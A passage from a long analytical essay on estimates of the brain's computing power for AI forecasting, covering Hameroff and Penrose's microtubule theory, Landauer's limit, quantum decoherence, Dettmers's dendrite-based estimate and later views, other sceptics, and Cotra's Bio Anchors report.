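where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the superposed arrangements of matter. Larger superpositions therefore collapse sooner. In Orch OR, each collapse is a moment of conscious experience. For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, which would match a 40-per-second brain rhythm, Hameroff calculated that about 2e10 tubulins would have to take part. If 0.1 per cent of each neuron's tubulins did so, this would involve about 20,000 neurons.

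Penrose also claims that human understanding is non-computable, meaning that no computer program could reproduce it. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, this wouldn't follow, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer with enough time and memory. Penrose therefore has to add that the collapse of the quantum state involves something non-computable.

### Counting tubulins

Hameroff multiplies a billion tubulins per neuron by 10 million switches per second to get 1e16 operations per second for one neuron. With 1e11 neurons, the brain's total is 1e27. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) point out in *Consciousness in the universe* that a conventional synapse count gives 1e16 for the entire brain. That count assumes 100 transmissions per second at every synapse, far more than the brain's energy supply seems to allow.

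Hameroff writes that this pushed the point at which computers would match brains "far into the future", but gives no date. He told AI researchers to simulate a paramecium first. This single-celled organism swims, finds food and avoids obstacles without synapses, and he believes it uses its microtubules to do so.

The inputs to the estimate are uncertain. KurzweilAI's *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe* (2001) also gives 1e27, but it uses 100 times fewer tubulins per neuron (10 million) and a switching rate 100 times faster (a billion times a second) than the later estimates. The New Atlantis reported that Hameroff gave a figure of 1e25 at a conference in 2009. The switching rate is an assumption. Hameroff based the time steps in his model on physicist Herbert Fröhlich's theory about molecules that vibrate in unison, and he offers 10 million per second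 only as an example.

The method also gives implausible results for other cells. According to KurzweilAI's page, all cells typically contain about 10 million tubulins. At a billion switches per second, a single skin cell would perform 1e16 operations per second, which equals Hameroff and Penrose's synapse-based estimate for a whole brain. Even if tubulins do switch this fast, the method multiplies the number of parts by their speed, which overstated the V100 chip's performance by a factor of 200,000.

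Hameroff and Penrose cite more direct evidence that microtubules matter. In one experiment, tadpoles stopped moving when a fluorescent anaesthetic bound to microtubules in their brains. But neurons depend on microtubules for structure and transport, so interfering with microtubules could affect behaviour even if they compute nothing.

Carlsmith assesses signals other than ordinary spikes and synapses by how fast, precise and common they are, and by the evidence that the brain uses them to perform tasks. On Hameroff's assumptions, tubulins would be extremely common and switch extremely fast, but the evidence that their switching helps with any task is weak. Carlsmith left non-quantum processing in microtubules out of his estimate, partly for lack of time.

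### The energy needed to erase a bit

Landauer's principle, a result in physics from 1961, sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing information. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves only one. This makes the computer more orderly, but the second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total disorder of the computer and its surroundings to fall. The computer therefore has to release some heat. The minimum per bit is

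E = k T ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 3e-21 joules. The brain uses up to about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 / 3e-21, or about 7e21 bits per second. The true limit is probably somewhat lower, since perhaps 40 per cent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling.

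The table applies the same minimum to several estimates. It assumes that each tubulin switch erases one bit and that each FLOP erases eight.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Minimum power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Carlsmith's range | 1e17 | 0.002 |
| Convolutional network for every neuron | 2e21 | 50 |
| Hameroff's 2009 figure | 1e25 | 30,000 |
| Hameroff's 2014 figure | 1e27 | 3 million |

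If the brain spent all its energy on erasing bits in microtubules, each of a neuron's billion tubulins could erase about 70 bits per second. Hameroff assumes that each tubulin switches 10 million times per second, which the brain's energy supply could not support unless nearly all of those switches erased no information.

Other physical limits are much looser. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform up to 5e50 operations per second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith also cites a 2017 study which found that cells assemble proteins using only about ten times Landauer's minimum energy, so living tissue may not always fall far short of that limit.

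### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and returns one, so it loses roughly one number's worth of information. If each number has 8 bits, an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 1e21 FLOP/s. Existing multiplication circuits also erase many bits in their intermediate steps. Carlsmith puts the limit for these circuits at about 1e19 FLOP/s, which implies that they erase about 700 bits per FLOP. His highest limit, 7e21 FLOP/s, assumes that each FLOP erases only one bit.

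These figures apply to a conventional computer with the brain's power supply. To turn them into a limit on the compute needed to match a brain, Carlsmith has to assume that a computer can match the brain with no more FLOPs than the number of bits the brain erases. Several experts he consulted thought it would need far fewer, but others disagreed. He finds the arguments about the brain's hardware more convincing than those about algorithms, though he notes that the hardware arguments don't depend much on Landauer's principle. He therefore considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that matching the brain takes more FLOP/s than these limits.

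The assumption could fail because the number of bits a calculation erases doesn't measure how hard it is. For example, finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to give a certain product can take an enormous number of FLOPs, but it need not lose any information, because each product has only one such pair. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer and then runs its steps backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. In theory, it could perform very long calculations while erasing few bits, although there is still some dispute about this. Michael Frank, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, thought that some processes in the brain might be nearly reversible and play a role in computation.

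Quantum computation would avoid the limit for a similar reason. Until a superposition collapses or interacts with its surroundings, each step is reversible, so it doesn't have to erase anything. An ordinary computer might also need vastly more operations than the quantum computer to get the same result. But Hameroff's 1e27 comes from the earlier, non-quantum model, in which each tubulin's new state replaces its old one. That model avoids the limit only if its rules are reversible and real tubulins can follow them while losing almost no heat.

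The limit doesn't apply to a detailed simulation of the brain, because ions can move without erasing any bits. Such a simulation could take far more than 7e21 FLOP/s.

### How long could a superposition last?

A superposition is useful for computation only while the system remains coherent, meaning its states keep a fixed relation to one another. Collisions and electrical forces from the surroundings destroy this relation, a process called decoherence. This is why many quantum computers must be kept extremely cold.

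The physicist Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen in a brain. If a neuron were both firing and not firing, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane. Collisions with other ions or with water would destroy the superposition in about 1e-20 seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a "kink", a boundary between regions of opposite electrical polarity that travels along the tube. If the kink were in two places at once, a nearby ion would destroy the superposition after about

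τ = 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s)

Here a is the distance to the ion, m is its mass and kT reflects the temperature. N is the number of elementary charges in the kink, q is the size of each charge, s is the distance between the kink's two positions, and ε₀ is a constant that sets the strength of electrical forces. With about 1,000 charges and distances of about 25 nanometres, the result is 1e-13 seconds. Thought and speech take 0.01 to 1 second, at least 100 billion times as long.

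Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (2002) that Orch OR involves each tubulin being in two shapes at once, not a kink being in two places. In their account, the tubulin's atomic nuclei are displaced by only about their own width, which makes s some ten million times smaller. They also replaced the kink's charge with the weaker field of a tubulin, whose positive and negative charges partly cancel, and allowed for water weakening electrical forces. These changes gave a time of 1e-5 to 1e-4 seconds.

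Those times are still at least 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds in Hameroff's calculation. To close the gap, Hagan and colleagues suggested that a gel of the protein actin surrounds microtubules and keeps the nearby water ordered. This would keep disruptive ions farther away and could extend coherence to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. This estimate is a calculation that assumes the shielding works, not a measurement of coherence.

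They also noted that Tegmark's formula predicts faster decoherence at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. A later paper, *Quantum Models of Mind*, argues that this criticism applies the formula to the wrong range of temperatures.

Hagan and colleagues had a good reason to object to the kink, since the lifetime of one quantum state may be a poor guide to the lifetime of another. But this also makes the theory hard to test, because the proposed state has changed and each version would need its own estimate of how long coherence lasts. Hameroff and Penrose's 2014 review no longer relies on changes in tubulin's shape and favours magnetic states instead. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* criticises such revisions as a way to escape contrary evidence.

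The disagreement matters for computation as well as consciousness. If a tubulin switches 10 million times a second, each step takes 1e-7 seconds. A microtubule would lose coherence long before completing one step by Tegmark's estimate, but an unshielded one could complete between 100 and 1,000 steps by the reply's estimate.

### What recent experiments measured

Newer experiments have found that microtubules respond to light in ways that may involve quantum effects. In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) studied tryptophan, a protein building block that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Their theory predicts superradiance, in which many molecules share the absorbed energy and emit light faster and more strongly than they would separately.

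The measurements, as *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* reports them, give the share of absorbed light that each sample re-emitted at about 25 °C:

| Sample | Light re-emitted (%) |
|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 |
| Separate tubulins | 6.8 |
| Assembled microtubules | 17.6 |

Assembling tubulins into microtubules therefore more than doubled the share, which fits the prediction. However, the microtubule results ranged from 12.7 to 21.3 per cent, so the lowest was barely above the share for free tryptophan. The strongest effects, in large structures such as bundles of microtubules in axons, have been modelled but not measured.

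According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, another experiment found that absorbed energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule, farther than the standard theory predicts but only about the length of one tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose also cite experiments in Japan in which single microtubules conducted alternating current in a distinctive way at certain frequencies.

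None of these experiments tested whether microtubules compute. The researchers supplied light or current and measured the output. They didn't show that a microtubule combines several inputs, stores a result or changes when a neuron fires. The Quantum Insider's *Study Finds Cells May Compute Faster Than Today's Quantum Computers* (2025) describes a proposal that superradiance lets cells transfer information within picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. But transferring information quickly isn't enough for computation, and a picosecond is far shorter than the 25 milliseconds in Hameroff's calculation.

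*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues for directly measuring quantum coherence in microtubules. A positive result would make the quantum proposal more plausible, but experimenters would still have to show that the brain uses this coherence to perform a task.

### If understanding cannot be computed

Penrose's argument for non-computability starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statements that those rules can't prove. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their understanding can't consist of following rules. A common reply is that the argument works only if mathematicians can be sure their own reasoning is consistent, and perhaps they can't.

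If Penrose is right that human understanding isn't computable, no amount of FLOP/s is enough to match a brain. His claim is therefore incompatible with using 1e27 FLOP/s as the compute needed, because if a computer that fast could do everything a person can, human understanding would be computable.

A forecaster therefore can't include non-computability as a very high number in a range of brain compute estimates. It needs a separate probability because, if Penrose is right, faster chips and larger budgets would never bring a computer closer to human understanding. The forecaster would also have to decide which tasks require the kind of understanding Penrose means, since a computer might do many jobs without it. Orch OR may not rule out other kinds of machine. KurzweilAI's page suggests that a quantum computer could be conscious if its superpositions collapsed in the way Penrose describes,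 but FLOP/s would be the wrong measure of progress towards building one.

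## Who forecast distant AI because neurons are complex?

The clearest forecast of distant AI based on neuron complexity came from the AI researcher Tim Dettmers. In a 2015 essay, he estimated that the brain performs at least 1e21 FLOP/s and concluded that computers would probably not match it until late this century. Most other sceptics at the time argued that nobody would understand the brain well enough in time, which doesn't require an estimate of brain compute. Dettmers still expects no human-level AI, but his recent argument is based on the limits of computer hardware instead of the complexity of neurons.

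### The early dates

The sceptics were mostly answering two people who had used low estimates of the brain's computing power to predict early dates for AI. One was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1998 he put the retina at about 1e9 instructions per second by comparing it with robot vision programs that did similar work. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much, so he scaled the figure up to roughly 1e14. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. His estimate is based on the retina's useful output, so it doesn't depend on how a neuron works inside.

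The other was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who counted synapses. *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (Thagard 2002) summarises his calculation as 1e11 neurons, with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, giving 2e16 calculations per second. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this by about 2020, and AI to reach human level about ten years later. He predicted that the "singularity", when AI would far exceed human intelligence and transform human life, would come in 2045. His latest book keeps that date, according to The New Republic's *The Prophet*. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him $10,000 that no computer would pass for human before 2030.

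### Dendrites as convolutional filters

Dettmers objected that Kurzweil's method leaves out the dendrites. He started from a standard model in which a neuron computes a weighted sum of its recent inputs, a nonlinear function turns the sum into a firing rate, and a random process determines whether the neuron fires. He then added weighted sums over space and time for the dendrites, and treated these as convolutional filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across its input. He compared a dendritic spike to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values in such a network.

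Dettmers wrote that dendritic processing alone raises the brain's complexity by several orders of magnitude. His references include the 2013 recordings from the mouse visual cortex, which suggested that dendritic spikes make neurons more selective but did not measure how much computation the neurons perform.

Dettmers based the length of the filters on the 80 to 200 milliseconds that people need to recognise an object reliably. At 30 video frames per second, this is 2.4 to 6 frames, and he chose 5 time steps. He then focused on two types of neuron in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. Granule neurons are tiny and very numerous. They send signals to Purkinje neurons, which are rare but have enormous dendritic trees.

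Dettmers's total is 1.075e21 FLOP/s. The table reconstructs that total from his inputs to within 7 per cent. It assumes that every weight in a filter is applied to every input 200 times a second, and that each application takes one multiplication and one addition.

| | Granule neurons | Purkinje neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 5e10 | 1e8 |
| Inputs per neuron (synapses × time steps) | 15 × 5 = 75 | 100,000 × 5 = 500,000 |
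| Weights per filter | 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 | 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 |
| Multiplications per neuron, each time | 4,500 | 2.5e10 |
| FLOP/s for all these neurons | 9e16 | 1e21 |

On this reconstruction, almost the entire estimate comes from Purkinje neurons, which make up about 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons. The total is so large because a convolutional network slides its filter, applying the same weight at many positions, whereas a real synapse sits at one place on one branch. If every input met only one weight, the total for both types of neuron would fall to about 2e16 FLOP/s, which is also Kurzweil's figure.

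Dettmers also writes that Purkinje neurons add up their inputs linearly. Several linear steps reduce to one weighted sum, so these neurons shouldn't need a separate filter. Nearly all of the estimate therefore comes from cells that, by his own description, behave much like point neurons.

Another difficulty is that Dettmers assigns almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum but almost all of its important functions to the cerebrum. He argues that the cerebellum still matters for intelligence, because it connects with most of the cerebral cortex and changes in it correlate with changes in non-verbal IQ. But a few people born without a cerebellum have learned to speak and reason, though with impairments. If an AI system could manage without most of what the cerebellum does, the compute it needs could be far below 1e21 even if the rest of the estimate were right.

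### Why he called it a lower bound

Dettmers considered 1.075e21 a minimum because his model omits many processes. It leaves out signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, which he thought might almost double the complexity. It also leaves out computation in dendritic spines (the tiny bumps that carry many synapses), electrical synapses, protein signalling, the control of genes, and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). He didn't include the compute needed for learning because nobody knew how the brain learns.

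An estimate that leaves things out is a lower bound only if the parts it includes aren't too high, and the Purkinje calculation probably is too high. Physical limits also make a much higher figure unlikely, since an ideal conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform only about 1e21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. A reader commenting on the essay cited Landauer's principle and put the brain's maximum at around 1e22 operations per second.

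### From 1e21 FLOP/s to a date

For his starting point, Dettmers used the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world. It performed 0.58e15 FLOP/s on a benchmark that tests how well a machine moves data as well as how fast it calculates. If computing speed doubles every T years, the date at which a supercomputer matches the brain is

year = 2015 + T × log₂(1.075e21 / 0.58e15)

The logarithm, about 21, is the number of doublings required. Dettmers got 2037 from Moore's law, 2053 from the average growth of the previous 60 years (a doubling every 1.8 years) and 2078 from a doubling every 3 years. The 2037 date implies a doubling about every 13 months, faster than the 18 to 24 months people usually mean by Moore's law.

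He thought 2078 might be quite accurate, because the speed of the networks that connect processors doubled only about every three years. He also found a date after 2100 plausible, because AI programs depend even more on moving data than the benchmark does, and because his estimate of the brain's computing power was a minimum. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that human-level AI would take at least a century.

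The same formula shows how much of the delay came from the brain estimate. Only the dates in the first row are Dettmers's own.

| FLOP/s required | Doubling every 13 months | Every 1.8 years | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.075e21 (Dettmers) | 2037 | 2053 | 2078 |
| 1e18 (smallest Branch-ELM for every neuron) | 2026 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 1e17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 2023 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 1e15 (more likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith) | 2016 | 2016 | 2017 |

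Dettmers's estimate puts the date 14 to 41 years later than the top of Carlsmith's range does. His hardware assumptions matter just as much, since the slowest growth rate puts the date 41 years later than the fastest. All of these dates are for when a single supercomputer would have enough run-time compute, not for a working AI system.

### Aeroplanes and better algorithms

Dettmers anticipated the objection that AI might not need as much compute as the brain. In a version he attributed to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, bird flight is extremely complicated, but aeroplanes fly better than birds using a much simpler principle. Dettmers agreed that AI doesn't have to copy every detail of the brain, but thought the question was which details it could leave out. He asked why anyone would reject his model as too complex when neurons resemble the convolutional networks that engineers already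 use.

A neuron can have the structure of a convolutional network and still do work that a few simple units could do, so the resemblance doesn't show how much computation to attribute to each neuron. When Jones and Kording tested a dendritic tree on images, a network of three ordinary units did as well or better. Tests like this can show how much to attribute, and so far they suggest much less than a complete convolutional network per neuron.

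He was harsher about the idea that better algorithms could make up for less compute, calling it "rather arrogant". He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve the brain, and that an organ that uses so much energy would have been under strong pressure to become efficient. The brain also has hundreds of types of neuron arranged in specialised circuits, and he doubted that a simple, general design could match them. Finally, he argued that the claim is unfalsifiable, because building such an algorithm would prove it but nothing could disprove it.

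The evolutionary argument is about energy, but a design that uses little energy in a cell can still take many FLOPs to simulate. Evolution also had to build brains from living cells, a restriction that engineers don't face.

The complaint about falsifiability doesn't help a forecaster much either. Someone predicting when AI will arrive has to give some probability to better algorithms, even if no experiment could rule them out, because leaving them out amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

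Dettmers also discussed image-recognition programs that already seemed to outperform people. He argued that naming objects in photographs is a small part of human vision, which also involves judging how things behave and what other people intend. This was a reasonable argument in 2015, when such programs did little more than label images.

### Dettmers's argument in 2025

Dettmers later became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and joined the Allen Institute for AI. In December 2025, Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything a person can. The essay doesn't mention dendrites, convolutional neurons or the figure of 1e21.

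It first argues that smaller transistors make calculation more efficient, but a processor still has to fetch data from memory, and larger memories are slower because they are physically farther away. Dettmers also argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, better graphics processors provided much of that growth for AI. He thinks their performance for the price peaked around 2018, apart from one-off gains such as using less precise numbers, and that AI developers have only one or two years of affordable scaling left. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, for which he considers training data too expensive to collect.

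Dettmers has therefore kept the half of his 2015 essay about memory, networks and electricity and dropped the half about neurons. He now mentions the brain only in a passage about food, where he argues that the calories available to an animal limit the size of its brain, and that humans have reached their limit. In 2015 he used a similar point to argue that engineers couldn't beat the brain's algorithms, but now he uses it as an example of a physical limit on intelligence.

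His view of simple designs has changed too. The 2025 essay calls the transformer, the general-purpose network behind most current AI systems, close to physically optimal, and he no longer argues that AI needs thousands of specialised structures like those in the brain. This doesn't contradict the earlier essay outright, because a design can suit computer chips and still fall short of a brain.

In January 2026 Dettmers wrote that an AI model had produced more than 95 per cent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation, and that he had then edited it. Its wording may therefore reflect his views less closely than the wording of the 2015 essay does, though the main argument is presumably his.

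### Counting every protein

Thagard, a philosopher at the University of Waterloo, had already argued in 2002 that Kurzweil's estimate was too low. He counted proteins instead of dendrites. Proteins in a cell can act as switches, and hormones let a neuron influence distant cells it has no synapses with. Thagard calculated that the brain performs about 1e23 calculations per second if every protein is a small processor and a neuron can influence a million others through hormones.

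Thagard multiplies a billion proteins per cell by 100 billion neurons and gets 1e17, but the correct product is 1e20. With that correction, his method gives 1e26. He also doesn't include a rate, so he implicitly assumes that each protein acts on each of the million neurons once a second.

Thagard's assumptions are a bigger problem than his arithmetic. A hormone that reaches a million neurons doesn't carry a million separate messages from every protein in the cell that released it. A program could represent the hormone's concentration with one number per region and update it slowly, since Thagard notes that some effects last for hours or days. He gives strong evidence that brain chemistry affects emotion and decisions, but this doesn't imply that reproducing those effects takes much compute.

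Thagard gave no date for human-level AI. He said that 1e23 was less than Kurzweil expected computers to reach by 2060, so even on Thagard's own figures, the need for extra compute would cause a delay of less than 40 years. He also made a separate argument about software, that emotions direct people to what matters, and he doubted that programmers could give computers anything equivalent. He still expected computers to show great intelligence in special areas such as chess, where one had already beaten the world's best player.

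In a 2021 Nautilus article about the seven-layer surrogate network, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies concluded that the brain was much more capable than people had thought, and that simulating it biologically would take enormous resources. He called this bad news for scientists who model human minds, but didn't say when AI would match people. He also noted that the surrogate ran about 2,000 times faster than the original equations.

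### Sceptics who wanted understanding first

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the singularity would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought the necessary software was missing. Researchers could get it by understanding the brain, copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves expected all three to take too long. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* describes Allen as accusing Kurzweil's side of vastly underestimating the brain's complexity, which could be mistaken for a claim about FLOP/s.

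Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that a "complexity brake" would slow progress towards AI. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more. They argue that copying the brain wouldn't avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their comparison with simulating a bird's flight, which requires knowing how the parts work together as well as the anatomy. This is a good objection to copying a brain from a scan, but a weaker one to building AI from scratch, since aeroplanes fly without copying birds. AI Impacts found too little evidence in the article to judge whether progress would be so slow.

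The neuroscientist Linden (2011) made a similar case in *The Singularity is Far*. Kurzweil expected tiny robots to travel through the brain by the late 2020s and people to upload their minds to computers by the late 2030s. Linden accepted that data about the brain were growing exponentially but thought that understanding grew only linearly, so he wrote that Kurzweil's timetable needed a "miracle" in the 2020s. He didn't claim that either goal was impossible, and his argument doesn't depend on a compute estimate.

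Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* that a sufficiently detailed scan might let engineers reproduce a brain without understanding it. Neuron complexity could then matter, because engineers who don't know which details are important would have to simulate more of them, which takes more compute. Linden's argument could therefore become similar to Dettmers's, but only for people who plan to build AI by copying brains.

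In 2010, the biologist PZ Myers argued with Kurzweil about a different quantity, the amount of information in the brain's design. Slashdot readers debated the exchange under *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*. Kurzweil had reasoned that the design must fit in the genome, which he thought would compress to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half of that for the brain. Myers objected that a brain develops through countless interactions between proteins, cells and their surroundings, so nobody can work out the result from the DNA sequence alone.

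Myers was right that a short description can be very hard to interpret, but his point was about understanding how a brain develops. He gave no FLOP/s figure and no date for human-level AI. Kurzweil's number doesn't limit compute either, since a program of a few lines can take a supercomputer years to run.

### The predictions in December 2026

Most of these forecasts are for dates still in the future. The hardware predictions are the easiest to check, using Carlsmith's 2020 figures for the V100 chip (1e14 FLOP/s for about $10,000) and the Fugaku supercomputer (4e17 FLOP/s).

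| Prediction | Date | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: cheap computers reach 1e14 instructions per second | 2020s | Roughly right; a $10,000 chip was already that fast in 2020 |
| Kurzweil: a $1,000 computer reaches 2e16 calculations per second | About 2020 | Wrong by a factor of about 2,000, though supercomputers were faster than this |
| Kurzweil: AI reaches human level | About 2030 | Not yet due |
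| Dettmers (2015): a supercomputer reaches 1.075e21 FLOP/s | 2037 to 2078 | Not yet due |
| Dettmers (2025): affordable scaling ends | 2026 or 2027 | Not yet settled; AI kept improving quickly in 2026 |
| Allen and Greaves: no singularity | By 2045 | Not yet due |

The hardware results don't show whose brain estimate was right. Moravec could be right about the price of 1e14 instructions per second but wrong that a brain needs no more than that. Testing the estimates requires seeing what AI systems can do with a given amount of compute, which a later section examines.

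Dettmers's earliest date may also depend on how he would measure speed today. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, nominally performs about 1e15 FLOP/s with low-precision numbers, so a million of them would nominally reach 1e21 FLOP/s. He would probably object that nominal speed doesn't account for the time chips spend waiting for data, which is why he chose a stricter benchmark.

The sceptics' least accurate assumption was that building AI from scratch would be slow. Developers trained large networks on data without first explaining or copying the brain, and progress has been much faster than Allen and Greaves expected. Linden may still be right that neuroscientists' understanding of the brain grows slowly, but AI developers have not needed it.

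## Which brain quantity does an AI forecast need?

A forecaster needs to know how much compute it takes to train a human-level AI system and when someone will be able to afford it. A brain compute estimate helps with the first question but not the second. The best-known forecast of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, gave a median date of about 2050. Raising the compute requirement a millionfold would delay such a date by about 60 years if compute doubled every three years, but by only about six years at the growth rate researchers have since estimated. Cotra's date now looks too late mainly because she expected slower growth.

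### Six ways to measure a brain

Neuron complexity would affect some measures of the brain much more than others.

| Quantity | Rough figure | Effect of complex neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to simulate a brain | 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s | Raises it directly |
| Compute sufficient to match its performance | 1e15 FLOP/s | Raises it only if cheaper methods can't do the same work |
| Compute over a human lifetime | 1e24 FLOPs | Raises it in proportion to the FLOP/s figure used |
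| Compute over all of evolution | 1e41 FLOPs | Raises it if other animals' neurons are complex too |
| Adjustable connections | 1e14 to 1e15 | Probably little |
| Memory | 1e14 to 1e16 bytes | Probably little |

The number of adjustable connections matters because it corresponds to the number of parameters in an artificial network, and larger networks generally need more training data. If a neuron learns only by changing its synapses, as Beniaguev and colleagues assume, a complex neuron could take thousands of times more arithmetic to simulate than a point neuron without having any more connections to adjust.

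Memory is a separate limit on any machine meant to match a brain. Carlsmith cites a brain simulation by Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synaptic weight, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Modelling neurons as complex would add little to the memory needed. The smallest Branch-ELM has 15 memory units per neuron, or 1.5e12 numbers for the whole brain, which is less than 2 per cent of the number of synapses.

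### Compute over a lifetime

A simple way to get from a brain compute estimate to a training figure is to treat growing up as a training run. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so with Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s,

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOPs

With the much higher estimate based on complex neurons,

1e21 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e30 FLOPs

The choice of age matters far less than the choice of brain estimate. Counting only up to age five would lower both totals about sixfold, while the two brain estimates differ by a factor of a million.

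The lifetime calculation assumes that an AI system would learn as efficiently as a person. But evolution has already shaped the structure and instincts of a newborn's brain, and the lifetime figure leaves out the compute that took. Counting all of evolution instead probably includes far too much, since most of the animals that ever lived contributed nothing to human intelligence.

### How Bio Anchors worked

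Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to combine these ways of counting in one forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. When she shared it in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey in which respondents relied on Bio Anchors for their AI timelines more often than on any other source, apart from their own reasoning.

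Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if many copies of it ran. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 algorithms, then projected when that much would become affordable. Her compute estimate combined six "anchors", each based on a different comparison with biology. The table gives each anchor's median and weight from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

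| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOPs) | Weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e28 | 5 |
| Neural network, short tasks | 1e32 | 15 |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3e34 | 30 |
| Neural network, long tasks | 1e37 | 20 |
| Genome | 1e33 | 10 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10 |
| None (all the anchors are too low) | | 10 |

The lifetime anchor is 10,000 times higher than the simple product, 1e24. Cotra raised it partly because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low figure implied a substantial chance that the compute used for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, would already have been enough for transformative AI.

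For evolution, she assumed about 1e21 animals alive at any time, each with a nematode's brain performing about 1e4 FLOP/s, over the 1e16 seconds since neurons first appeared. Multiplying the three gives 1e41 FLOPs. The compute estimate for the human brain hardly affects this total. Even at 1e21 FLOP/s per brain, the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would add at most about 1e41 FLOPs, doubling the total.

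Ahuja and Schmidt tried to cap the evolution figure using the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. They converted this energy to FLOPs, which gave an upper limit of 6e40 at the efficiency of a human brain and 2e40 at the efficiency of a whole human body. Both limits are somewhat below Cotra's estimate. But the conversion depends on a brain compute estimate, so if a brain performed a million times more FLOP/s on the same energy, the limits would be a million times higher.

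### Brain size and task length

The three neural network anchors have 65 per cent of the weight, so they largely determine the result. They don't describe anything that happened in biology. They estimate what it would take to train an artificial network about as powerful as a brain, using this relationship:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a model that reads, a subjective second covers about three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. D is the number of examples of that length needed for training, which grows with the number of parameters.

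Cotra based F on Carlsmith's work. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that she assumed a transformative model would have to be about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient. That makes F about 1e16 FLOPs. With this F, the short-task anchor of 1e32 FLOPs implies 1e16 subjective seconds of training, or about 300 million years of experience. So even under this anchor, the model would learn from far more data than a person does.

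The horizon length is more uncertain than the brain estimate. Cotra's short tasks run from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium tasks up to about 12 days and her long tasks up to 32 years. This range covers nine orders of magnitude, compared with six between brain estimates of 1e15 and 1e21 FLOP/s. Cotra considered horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in her report. Karnofsky thought she probably leaned too far towards long tasks, because a model might learn to write an essay by practising one sentence at a time, without a million attempts at whole essays.

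The genome anchor uses the same F but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million. The model therefore needs far fewer training examples, but Cotra assumed that each would take years, because evolution gets feedback on a set of genes only after an animal has lived with them.

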